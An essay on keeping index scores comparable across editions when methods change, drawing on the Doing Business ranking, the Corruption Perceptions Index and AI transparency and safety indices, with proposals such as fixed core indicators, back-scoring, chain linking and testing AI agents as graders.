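Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run Doing Business, accepted that the changes in method explained some of Chile's fall but argued that other countries had also reformed faster. Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) quotes his figures for the reports from 2014 to 2017, which credit Chile with two reforms, Colombia with six and Mexico with eight. Faster reform elsewhere can lower a country's rank, but it doesn't account for most of Chile's fall. Romer's fixed ranking also includes other countries' progress on the variables he used, and Chile lost only five places in it.

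The Bank also had a good reason to change the method, because an outside review in 2013 had recommended broader indicators. It added or revised measures of gender differences, the reliability of electricity and trade across borders. In a reply to Sandefur and Wadhwa that the Center for Global Development published, a Bank representative said that the Bank discouraged comparisons between years because of these changes, and did not accept that shifts caused by the method were an important criticism of the index.

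That defence is hard to reconcile with how the Bank promoted the ranking. A government can't use a ranking to see whether its reforms worked unless it can compare one year with another. According to Sandefur and Wadhwa, the 2013 reviewers had also recommended dropping the overall ranking, but the Bank kept it. The World Bank's *Doing Business External Audit* (2018) observed that the media and policymakers paid particular attention to changes over time. It suggested publishing a second set of indicators and rankings under a different name, limited to the parts with no major change in method. Readers could then have used one set for the current year and the other for trends.

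Sandefur and Wadhwa also objected to the timing of the choices. They thought nobody had targeted Chile deliberately, but argued that the Bank's staff would surely have reconsidered an innocent change that moved Chile to first place. Staff who see the results before settling the method can keep or discard changes according to whether the effects look plausible to them. Ranking Digital Rights reduced this risk by publishing its draft indicators, a pilot study and its final list before it finished collecting evidence.

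Outsiders could check Chile's rank only because the Bank published its data indicator by indicator. Sandefur and Wadhwa report that the Bank had removed the older rankings from its historical data, so the pair had to copy them from old PDF reports. Removing ranks that aren't comparable prevents some misuse, but it also removes the record of what the Bank told governments at the time.

*The World Bank’s Deregulation Guide Goes Down in Flames* describes Bachelet's call for an investigation and the suggestion by some Chilean officials that the country's poor rank might have helped Piñera win back the presidency. Nobody has shown that it did, and the fall in rank they pointed to came mostly from new measurements.

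### How the ranking ended

The World Bank stopped publishing Doing Business in September 2021, after investigators found that staff had improperly altered data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, including data on China. The earlier problem with Chile came from changes in the criteria, which were made openly, and anyone with the data could measure their effect. Recalculating the ranks with a fixed method does not detect altered data, because it relies on the same data.

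AI indices can have both faults. Outsiders can test a change of criteria if an index publishes its indicator scores, but to find a wrong entry they also need the evidence behind each score. The Stanford team publishes the scores and the evidence for the transparency index. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence but not the individual grades, so outsiders can't recalculate a score.

### A declared break in the Corruption Perceptions Index

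Transparency International has published the Corruption Perceptions Index since 1995. It combines surveys and expert assessments from other organisations into a score for how corrupt people think each country's public sector is. Before 2012, a country's score could change for reasons unrelated to that country. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Post-2012 CPI Scores Can’t Be Compared Across Time, Either* (2014) lists several, including changes in how the sources were combined, which countries were included and how corrupt other countries appeared.

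In 2012 Transparency International simplified the method for its Corruption Perceptions Index and began using only one year's data from each source. It didn't recalculate the older scores, which it said were not comparable with one another, and began a new series. Transparency International's *Governments should hear the global outcry against corruption* (2012) explains that the organisation also replaced the 10-point scale with one from 0 to 100 to reflect the new method. It invited the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to test the method, and the centre concluded that the method passed all its statistical checks.

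Changing the scale was a sensible precaution, because readers are unlikely to subtract a 3.4 from a 36. Stanford's 2025 transparency index kept its 100-point total, so readers could easily subtract 58 from 41 without realizing that the criteria had changed.

Comparisons between years continued even after the corruption index adopted a new scale. FM magazine's *Struggling European nations seen as more corrupt, report shows* said that scores from different years could not be fully compared, but also reported that countries in crisis had dropped in the index and that Greece was now seen as more corrupt. Ranks probably make such comparisons easier, since a country's position still looks comparable when its score doesn't.

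According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, many people had tried to explain that the older scores weren't comparable, "without much apparent success". An archived reference article, *Corruption Perceptions Index*, describes one country whose score rose after a change in method. The media reported an improvement, but Transparency International's local chapter disowned the result.

The new series is better, but the blog's author doubted that scores after 2012 were comparable either, because the organisations that supply the underlying surveys may change their own methods. The AI Safety Index has the same weakness where it borrows from SaferAI. A second post, *More on CPI changes over time or not* (2014), sets that doubt aside, compares 2012 with 2013 and finds almost no notable changes in individual countries after allowing for noise. After a declared break, an index therefore needs several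 years with the same method before it shows a usable trend.

Transparency International could begin a new series because it expected to keep using its new method. AI indices would have serious difficulty doing the same, because the people who design them expect the subject to keep changing. If the Stanford team had labelled 2025 as the first year of a new series, the AI Index Report could hardly have printed 37, 58 and 40 as one trend, but the label would be of little use if the criteria changed again in 2026.

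### Where the AI indices differ

Ranking Digital Rights' method needs many unchanged questions. In 2020 the organization mostly added indicators and kept many of the old ones. The nine indicators that the transparency index kept in 2025 would allow a comparison, but a change in one answer would move a company's result by 11 percentage points. The AI Safety Index has no item scores to compare.

AI indices also cover far fewer companies than country rankings cover countries. Sandefur and Wadhwa could tell that Chile was unusual because they could compare it with the rest of the world. An index of eight or nine companies doesn't allow that comparison, so a large change at one company might reflect the method, a real change or the company's usual variation. Adding Somalia to a ranking of 190 countries barely mattered, whereas adding Mistral accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in the AI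 Safety Index's average. A small index is easier to re-grade, though. Ranking Digital Rights re-checked old scores for a dozen or so companies, and the AI indices have about as many.

AI companies also replace their products much faster. A country's laws on registering property change slowly, so when Chile lost 21 places in four years, economists had good reason to suspect the ranking. Ranking Digital Rights grades services such as Gmail and YouTube, which continue from one edition to the next. All nine companies in both recent editions of the transparency index had changed their flagship models by the second. A large swing in an AI company's score is therefore less suspicious in itself, and an index that keeps the same questions may still be scoring a different product.

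The most important difference may be who supplies the evidence. Ranking Digital Rights counts only information that is already public. Transparency International relies on other organisations' surveys. Doing Business sent questionnaires to local professionals and checked the results with governments, which gave the governments some chance to influence them.

In the transparency index, a company can lose points on an unchanged question because it declined to write a report, as may have happened to Mistral in 2025. Ranking Digital Rights did not have this problem, so applying its method to the AI scores would remove the effect of new questions but not the effect of a missing report.

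## Methods that keep scores comparable

The three AI indices already use some of the methods in this table that let readers compare editions, but none uses all of them.

| Practice | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps indicators | 100 of 100 in 2024, 9 of 100 in 2025 | All 35 in 2026, with 2 added | New scorecard in May 2025 |
| Compares matched companies | Yes, for nine companies and for six | Prints each company's previous grade, but no matched average | No |
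| Publishes item scores | Yes, with the evidence | No, only domain grades | Category scores on the homepage |
| Logs its changes | Counts the changes by type and gives six reasons | Names the new indicators in 2026, but has no map from 42 to 33 for Summer 2025 | Blog posts, none on changes to scores |
| Dates its versions | Yes | Yes | No |

The methods that would fill the gaps differ in cost, and some work only if the index team starts using them before it changes the criteria.

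### What exam boards do

Exam boards have the same problem whenever they replace an exam paper. Kolen (2025), in *Linking and Equating I*, gives the example of a 40-question test on which the average score rises from 27 in one year to 30 in another, with different questions each time. Without more information, nobody can tell whether the candidates were better or the questions were easier. Equating is the set of methods test makers use to separate these two effects and adjust the scores.

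*Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, lists designs for collecting the missing information, and two of them suit an index. In the single-group design, the same people take both tests, so any systematic difference between their two scores comes from the tests. In the anchor design, two groups take different tests that share a block of questions. According to *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to a statistics program, this design assumes that the shared block accounts for all the difference in ability between the groups. The remaining difference in scores is then due to the difference in difficulty between the tests.

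An index's criteria are like an exam paper, and the companies scored in a given year are like the candidates. Scoring one year's companies on both the old and new criteria is a single-group design. Comparing two years on the indicators kept in both uses those indicators as an anchor.

Test makers also use equating, which converts a score on one exam paper into the equivalent score on another, but AI indices are too small for that. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 methods using data from 1,000 real exams, with samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates and exam papers that shared 18% to 40% of their content. The two latest editions of the transparency index share nine companies and 9% of their questions. An index can borrow equating designs, but it should report a separate score on the shared questions instead of converting the totals.

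### A fixed core of indicators

A fixed core is a group of indicators that the index team promises not to change for several editions. The team has to freeze each indicator's definition, notes and example answer. Each edition then has a score on the full list of indicators, which describes the current year, and a score on the core, which goes into the trend chart.

The nine indicators that survived in 2025 are the ones left after the team changed everything else. They weren't chosen for this purpose, so they may not represent the whole list. In *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker tested how much this matters using data from professional certification exams. They suggest that the shared questions may not need to match the whole exam in content or difficulty if the exam measures only one thing.

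Transparency appears to have more than one dimension. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored considerably lower than other companies for transparency about the resources behind their models but slightly higher for transparency about how people use them. A core made up mostly of questions about computing power could therefore show a different trend from one made up mostly of questions about policies. The safest choice is to take indicators from all three domains in proportion to each domain's size.

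If every company already satisfies an indicator, its average can only fall, and if no company does, it can only rise. All 13 companies earned the point on four of the 2025 indicators. In the model domain, between four and eight companies earned the point on 15 of the 30 indicators. Those 15 would be good candidates for a core because their scores can move either way.

Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker also found that using all the questions two exams share may be better than picking a smaller block. Similarly, an index could compare two particular editions on every indicator that did not change between them, and use only the core indicators for longer trends.

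A fixed core of indicators adds no grading work, since those indicators are part of the list anyway. But the team can't improve them for several years, even if it thinks of better ones.

### How large the core must be

Nine indicators for nine companies give 81 yes-or-no results. If half are yes and each is independent of the others, the standard error of the average score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 81), or 5.6 points out of 100. At a pass rate of 30% it is 5.1 points. The standard error is roughly how far the average would typically be from the average on a very long list of similar questions. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is larger, about 7.9 points, because both years contribute error.

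A paired comparison matches each result with the same company's result on the same question in the earlier edition. It is more precise than an unpaired comparison because lasting differences in how much companies disclose and how hard questions are cancel out. Only the results that change affect the comparison. If a share *c* of *N* results changes and the gains and losses nearly balance, the standard error of the change is about √(*c* ÷ *N*).

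A reasonable value for *c* is 20%. Between 2023 and 2024, when the indicators stayed the same, the eight matched companies gained a net 151 points on 800 results, so at least 19% of the results changed. The last column of this table is twice the paired standard error, a common threshold for treating a change as more than noise.

| Core indicators | Results for nine companies | Standard error of one average | Standard error of a change, unpaired | Standard error of a change, paired | Smallest clear change |
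|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 81 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 225 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 360 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

With nine shared indicators, a 6-point fall, which is how far the matched companies fell in 2025, would be indistinguishable from noise. With 25, it would be just large enough to detect. Detecting a 5-point change would take 36. Many test designers want shared questions to make up 20% to 25% of an exam, which would be 20 to 25 indicators on a list of 100.

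These figures are optimistic for claims about AI developers in general, because a company's results tend to change together. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and emissions all in the same year. The usual correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of indicators and *r* is the correlation between changes in one company's results. Even if *r* is only 0.1, the paired standard error becomes 6.7 points with nine indicators, 5.5 with 25 and 5.2 with 40. Because there are so few companies, it never falls below 4.7, however many indicators are added.

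The 2025 scores show how large this effect can be. The nine matched companies' totals changed by between −37 and +31 points, so the standard error of their average change is 6.9 points, which is larger than the average fall. Some of that spread comes from the new criteria. The correction is unnecessary for a claim about only those nine companies, because a company becoming more secretive on every topic is part of the change being measured.

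A core score is also a poor guide to any single company, because with 25 indicators the paired standard error for one company is about 9 points. It is more useful to list the results that changed and quote the two disclosures side by side, as Wan and colleagues do for five examples. Across nine companies, about 45 results would change in a typical year, few enough for the team to recheck each one for grading errors.

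### Scoring one year under both versions

When a team rewrites its criteria, it can score every company on both the old and the new criteria for one year. Both scores use the same documents, so any difference between a company's two totals comes from the criteria or from grading error.

To score companies under the old criteria as well in 2025, the Stanford team would have had to grade 13 companies on the 91 old indicators that it had changed or dropped. This would have added 1,183 decisions, each by two graders, to the 1,300 it made. Limiting the exercise to the nine matched companies would cut the extra decisions to 819.

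The burden on companies may be a bigger obstacle. A form with both sets of questions would have had 191 items, and only seven of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to answer 100. The team could avoid the longer form by grading the answers to the new questions against the old criteria, but companies would then get a zero on some old questions only because the form no longer asked them.

The team would also have to publish the gap between the old and new totals for each company. The average gap would not correct individual scores well, because new criteria can raise one company's score and lower another's.

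### Back-scoring archived documents

Graders can back-score an earlier edition after the criteria have changed, because the documents they need already exist. They apply the newer scoring notes to the earlier reports and ignore anything published after the earlier cut-off date. Grading reports from both years in mixed order helps keep them from treating one year more strictly than the other.

For the transparency index, it makes sense to back-score only the 36 indicators that the team made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. For the nine matched companies, this would take 324 decisions, about a quarter of the number in the full 2025 edition, and require nothing from them. It would show, for example, how many of the nine would already have met the stricter standard for describing capabilities in 2024.

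Back-scoring, or grading the old reports against the new criteria, makes the earlier year look less transparent than it was because the old reports cover only the old questions. This understates any decline and overstates any improvement. Grading the new reports against the old criteria has the opposite bias, since the new form omits some of the old questions. Doing both would give a range that should contain the true change if missing questions are the main source of error.

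### Chain linking

Chain linking joins two series through a year in which the team scored both versions. Suppose the link year is year 2, the old criteria cover years 1 and 2, and the new criteria cover years 2 and 3. The change over the whole period is then:

change from year 1 to year 3 = (old score in year 2 − old score in year 1) + (new score in year 3 − new score in year 2)

Each bracket compares two scores on the same criteria. In this invented example, the same companies appear in all three years.

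| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old criteria | 50 | 54 | not scored |
| New criteria | not scored | 40 | 44 |
| Linked series | 50 | 54 | 58 |

An index that published only the scores under each year's current criteria would show 50, 40 and 44, a fall of 6 points. The linked series shows a rise of 8 points because the companies improved by 4 points on each list of criteria.

Scores can also be linked by multiplying instead of adding, which makes the year 3 score 44 × 54 ÷ 40, or 59.4. Economists often link price indices this way, but those have no upper limit. Here, a later score of 80 on the new criteria would become 108 out of 100. Adding can also push a score above 100, although less easily, so it is better to publish the linked changes than the linked totals.

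Chain-linking requires each link to compare the same companies. Errors build up across links, so if each link has a standard error of 5 points, a chain of three has one of almost 9. The method also assumes that progress on one list of questions is worth as much as progress on another. If companies improved on the old questions mainly because they had learned how to answer them, the linked series would include that gain permanently.

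The 2024 and 2025 transparency indices have no link year. Back-scoring could provide a partial one for the 36 derived indicators, together with the nine that the team kept.

### Separate figures for different groups of companies

Reporting matched companies separately takes almost no extra work, because the index team already has the scores. The team could print the change for matched companies, and for those that wrote their own reports both times, beside the headline average. It could also print the first-draft scores to show how much of a company's score came from the response stage.

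Separate averages still don't isolate the effect of a company writing its own report. The Stanford team could measure that effect directly by preparing its own reports on two or three companies that had agreed to write one, and scoring them before opening the companies' versions. The gap between the two scores for the same company would be the effect of the reporting method. Preparing these reports would take staff time, but the team would need only a few.

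In 2024 the team also recorded which disclosures were new. If it did this in every edition, it could publish a second score based only on information that was public before it contacted the companies. That score would continue the 2023 edition's approach and show whether companies were disclosing more without being asked. It would also be useful if participation fell further.

### Version labels and a map of the indicators

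The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to scores that combine many separate measures, sets a standard for consistency over time. Data meet it if they rest on the same concepts, definitions and methods, or if any differences are "explained and can be allowed for". Index publishers can explain differences by mapping old indicators to new ones, but they need a second set of scores to allow for them.

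The OECD also observes that neither the public nor policymakers generally read methodological notes. A warning in an appendix is therefore unlikely to reach the people who quote the average, so the version label has to be part of the score. Stanford CRFM called its 2024 edition v1.1 when planning it, which fits an edition with the same indicators as the previous one. Calling the 2025 edition v2.0 would have followed the software convention that a new first number means a break with earlier versions. Readers who see "58 on v1.1" and "41 on v2.0" are less likely to subtract one from the other without checking whether they are comparable.

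The map should take little extra work to make, since the team must have classified every indicator to count the changes. These entries show what it could look like.

| 2025 indicator | Origin | Comparison with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities taxonomy | Replaces two broader indicators | Back-score the 2024 reports |
| Data language composition | One of two indicators split from "data sources" | Back-score where the reports give enough detail |
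| Internal products and services | Retained, but now asks for the top five | Compare after checking the notes |
| Frequency of policy enforcement | Takes the place of questions on justifying enforcement and on appeals | None |
| Train-test overlap | New | None |

The map should also list the indicators that the team dropped, with a reason for each.

### Rewriting the list or keeping it

One reason to rewrite the old questions is that some reward empty answers, and keeping those to preserve the trend would mean consistently measuring the wrong thing. Another is that the technology changes. Developers now rely more on synthetic data and on models that use additional computing power when answering, and the 2023 list covers little of either.

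New questions can also prompt companies to disclose more. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made commitments to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. The 2025 index included a question about this for the first time, and eight of its 13 companies earned the point, some by disclosing their measures because of the index. The two groups of companies are different, but a frozen list would not have included the question.

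Companies also learn what graders want, which gets easier the longer the criteria stay the same. Exam boards limit this problem by keeping the questions shared between exams secret. An index can't do this because it publishes its criteria so that companies know what to disclose.

The risk of companies learning the test is more serious for some uses of an index than others. Wan and colleagues describe theirs as both a way to study companies and a way to influence them. If a company publishes its energy use only to earn a point, the index has still influenced it as intended, and the public has the figure. A company that rewrites a vague policy to match the example answer also gains a point but tells the public little. This risk is therefore a much stronger reason to fill the core with questions that require a specific, checkable fact than to have no core.

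The argument for keeping the same questions is that lawmakers and companies can't judge whether disclosure has improved if the questions change each time. Changing them also lets an index team drop a question that most companies fail or add one that they will pass, and even a well-meant change can turn a decline in scores into a rise.

According to the OECD, whether an index should keep the same weights over time depends on its purpose. Fixed weights can be justified if the aim is to track how a set of variables changes, but the weights should change over time if the aim is to define best practice or set priorities. The same reasoning applies to the choice of indicators. A single score can't serve both purposes well, so an index with both aims needs two scores.

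A mixed design would keep 25 to 40 core indicators fixed for perhaps three editions and let the team change the other 60 to 75 freely. In a new question's first year, the team could publish the results but leave them out of the total, so that companies had a chance to answer before it counted. The team could replace a core indicator only after an edition that scored both the old and new versions, so that scores from before and after the change could be chain-linked.

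This would meet most of the objections on both sides, but a core indicator can still become less meaningful while its wording stays the same. IBM estimated in 2025 that its Granite model had cost $10 million, with only $2 million going to the final pre-training run. A question about the final training run misses most of such a model's cost. If developers shift more of their spending to other stages, a steady score on that question will reflect less and less of what they do. Someone still has to decide when a core question is obsolete, and the trial year only makes it easier to replace.

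### Missing evidence

Back-scoring needs the original documents, but companies edit and delete web pages. An index team can save a copy of every page it cites on the cut-off date. The transparency index has also become easier to re-grade because in 2025 the Stanford team encouraged companies to write self-contained answers instead of pointing to other documents, which might change. IBM, for example, put its risk test results directly in its report.

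Benchmarks are harder to repeat. If the Future of Life Institute adds a new safety test next year, it can't run that test on a closed model that its developer has since withdrawn. To keep scores comparable, it would need to run the old and new tests in the same edition and report both results.

Archives can't show how a company would have answered a question it was never asked. An index can avoid treating silence as a refusal by recording "not asked", "asked but not answered" and "answered but inadequate" separately. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives all three a zero when it compares totals. Recording them separately would also help with the AI Safety Index survey.

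### Letter grades

Only the Future of Life Institute has the individual grades behind the AI Safety Index, so it would have to make the editions more comparable itself. It has three ways to do this.

The easiest method is to publish the average change in grades from reviewers who graded the same domain in both editions. Most of the 2026 reviewers had served before, so most of the data probably exists. Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one wouldn't affect this figure, and the institute could combine enough grades to avoid revealing any one person's. The figure would still include changes in how strictly the returning reviewers graded.

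Another option is to ask reviewers for two grades in any domain that has new indicators, one with them and one without. In 2026, each reviewer in the current harms domain would have given every company one extra grade. The difference between the two grades would show how much the incidents and military indicators moved the scores. The OECD recommends the same kind of check for any composite score, which is to calculate the score with and without individual indicators to see how much the result depends on them.

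The institute could also give its panel some of the previous edition's evidence to grade again. With nine companies and six domains, each edition has 54 sets of evidence, so regrading three companies would add 18 sets, or a third more work. Lower grades the second time would mean that grading had become stricter, by roughly the difference between the two grades. Reviewers might remember their earlier grades, and three companies are a small sample, but this would be the only direct measure of whether the panel's standards had changed.

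### AI agents as graders

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of back-scoring, and the Stanford team has tested one on a related task. For the 2025 edition, it built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and gave it each indicator's definition, notes and example. The agent could run up to ten web searches per indicator on the company's own sites and could read PDF documents. For the six companies without reports, team members then compared the agent's findings with their own.

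| Domain | Indicators on which the team found more | Indicators on which the agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Model | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The figures are averages per company. The agent found more than the team for most companies. They tied on Alibaba, where each found more on 16 indicators. The agent did best on how people use the models, where the evidence is scattered across many pages. It did worst on the resources behind a model, which include computing power and energy, two of the most useful subjects for tracking trends. Wan and colleagues attribute this weakness to the need to read a few long documents closely.

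The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and the team needed expert knowledge to remove it. The test used a 2025 model, and newer models would probably miss less.

The comparison covers the evidence found, not the scores. The agent gave each indicator a zero or a one, but the team used only its evidence and explanations, and people decided every published score. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent would score indicators as the team does. The extra information found on 13 indicators wouldn't necessarily have added 13 points, since it may not have met the criteria.

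Back-scoring an archived report is a different task, because the agent would already have the company's answer and would only need to apply the notes. The Stanford team could test this by having an agent grade the answers behind its 1,300 published decisions from 2025 without seeing the results. It could then compare the agent's rate of agreement with those decisions to the agreement rate between its two human graders. The direction of the errors matters as much as their number, because an agent that is usually too generous raises scores overall, while one that errs equally in both directions adds noise.

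The main advantage of grading with an AI agent is that one model can grade every edition in a single run, so a constant bias would largely cancel out of the trend. The bias might not be constant, though, because companies' 2025 answers are longer and follow the example format more closely than their earlier ones, and an agent might give credit for the format. AI companies also retire old models, so a team that uses an agent should expect to re-grade all earlier editions whenever it changes the model.

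Using agents also creates a conflict of interest, because the index rates the companies that make the best ones. In the Stanford test, an Anthropic model searched for evidence about Anthropic. It found more than the team on 13 indicators and less on 9, close to the average for all six companies, so its findings show no sign of favouritism. Grading leaves more room for favouritism, and a simple check would be to run agents from two competing companies on the same reports.
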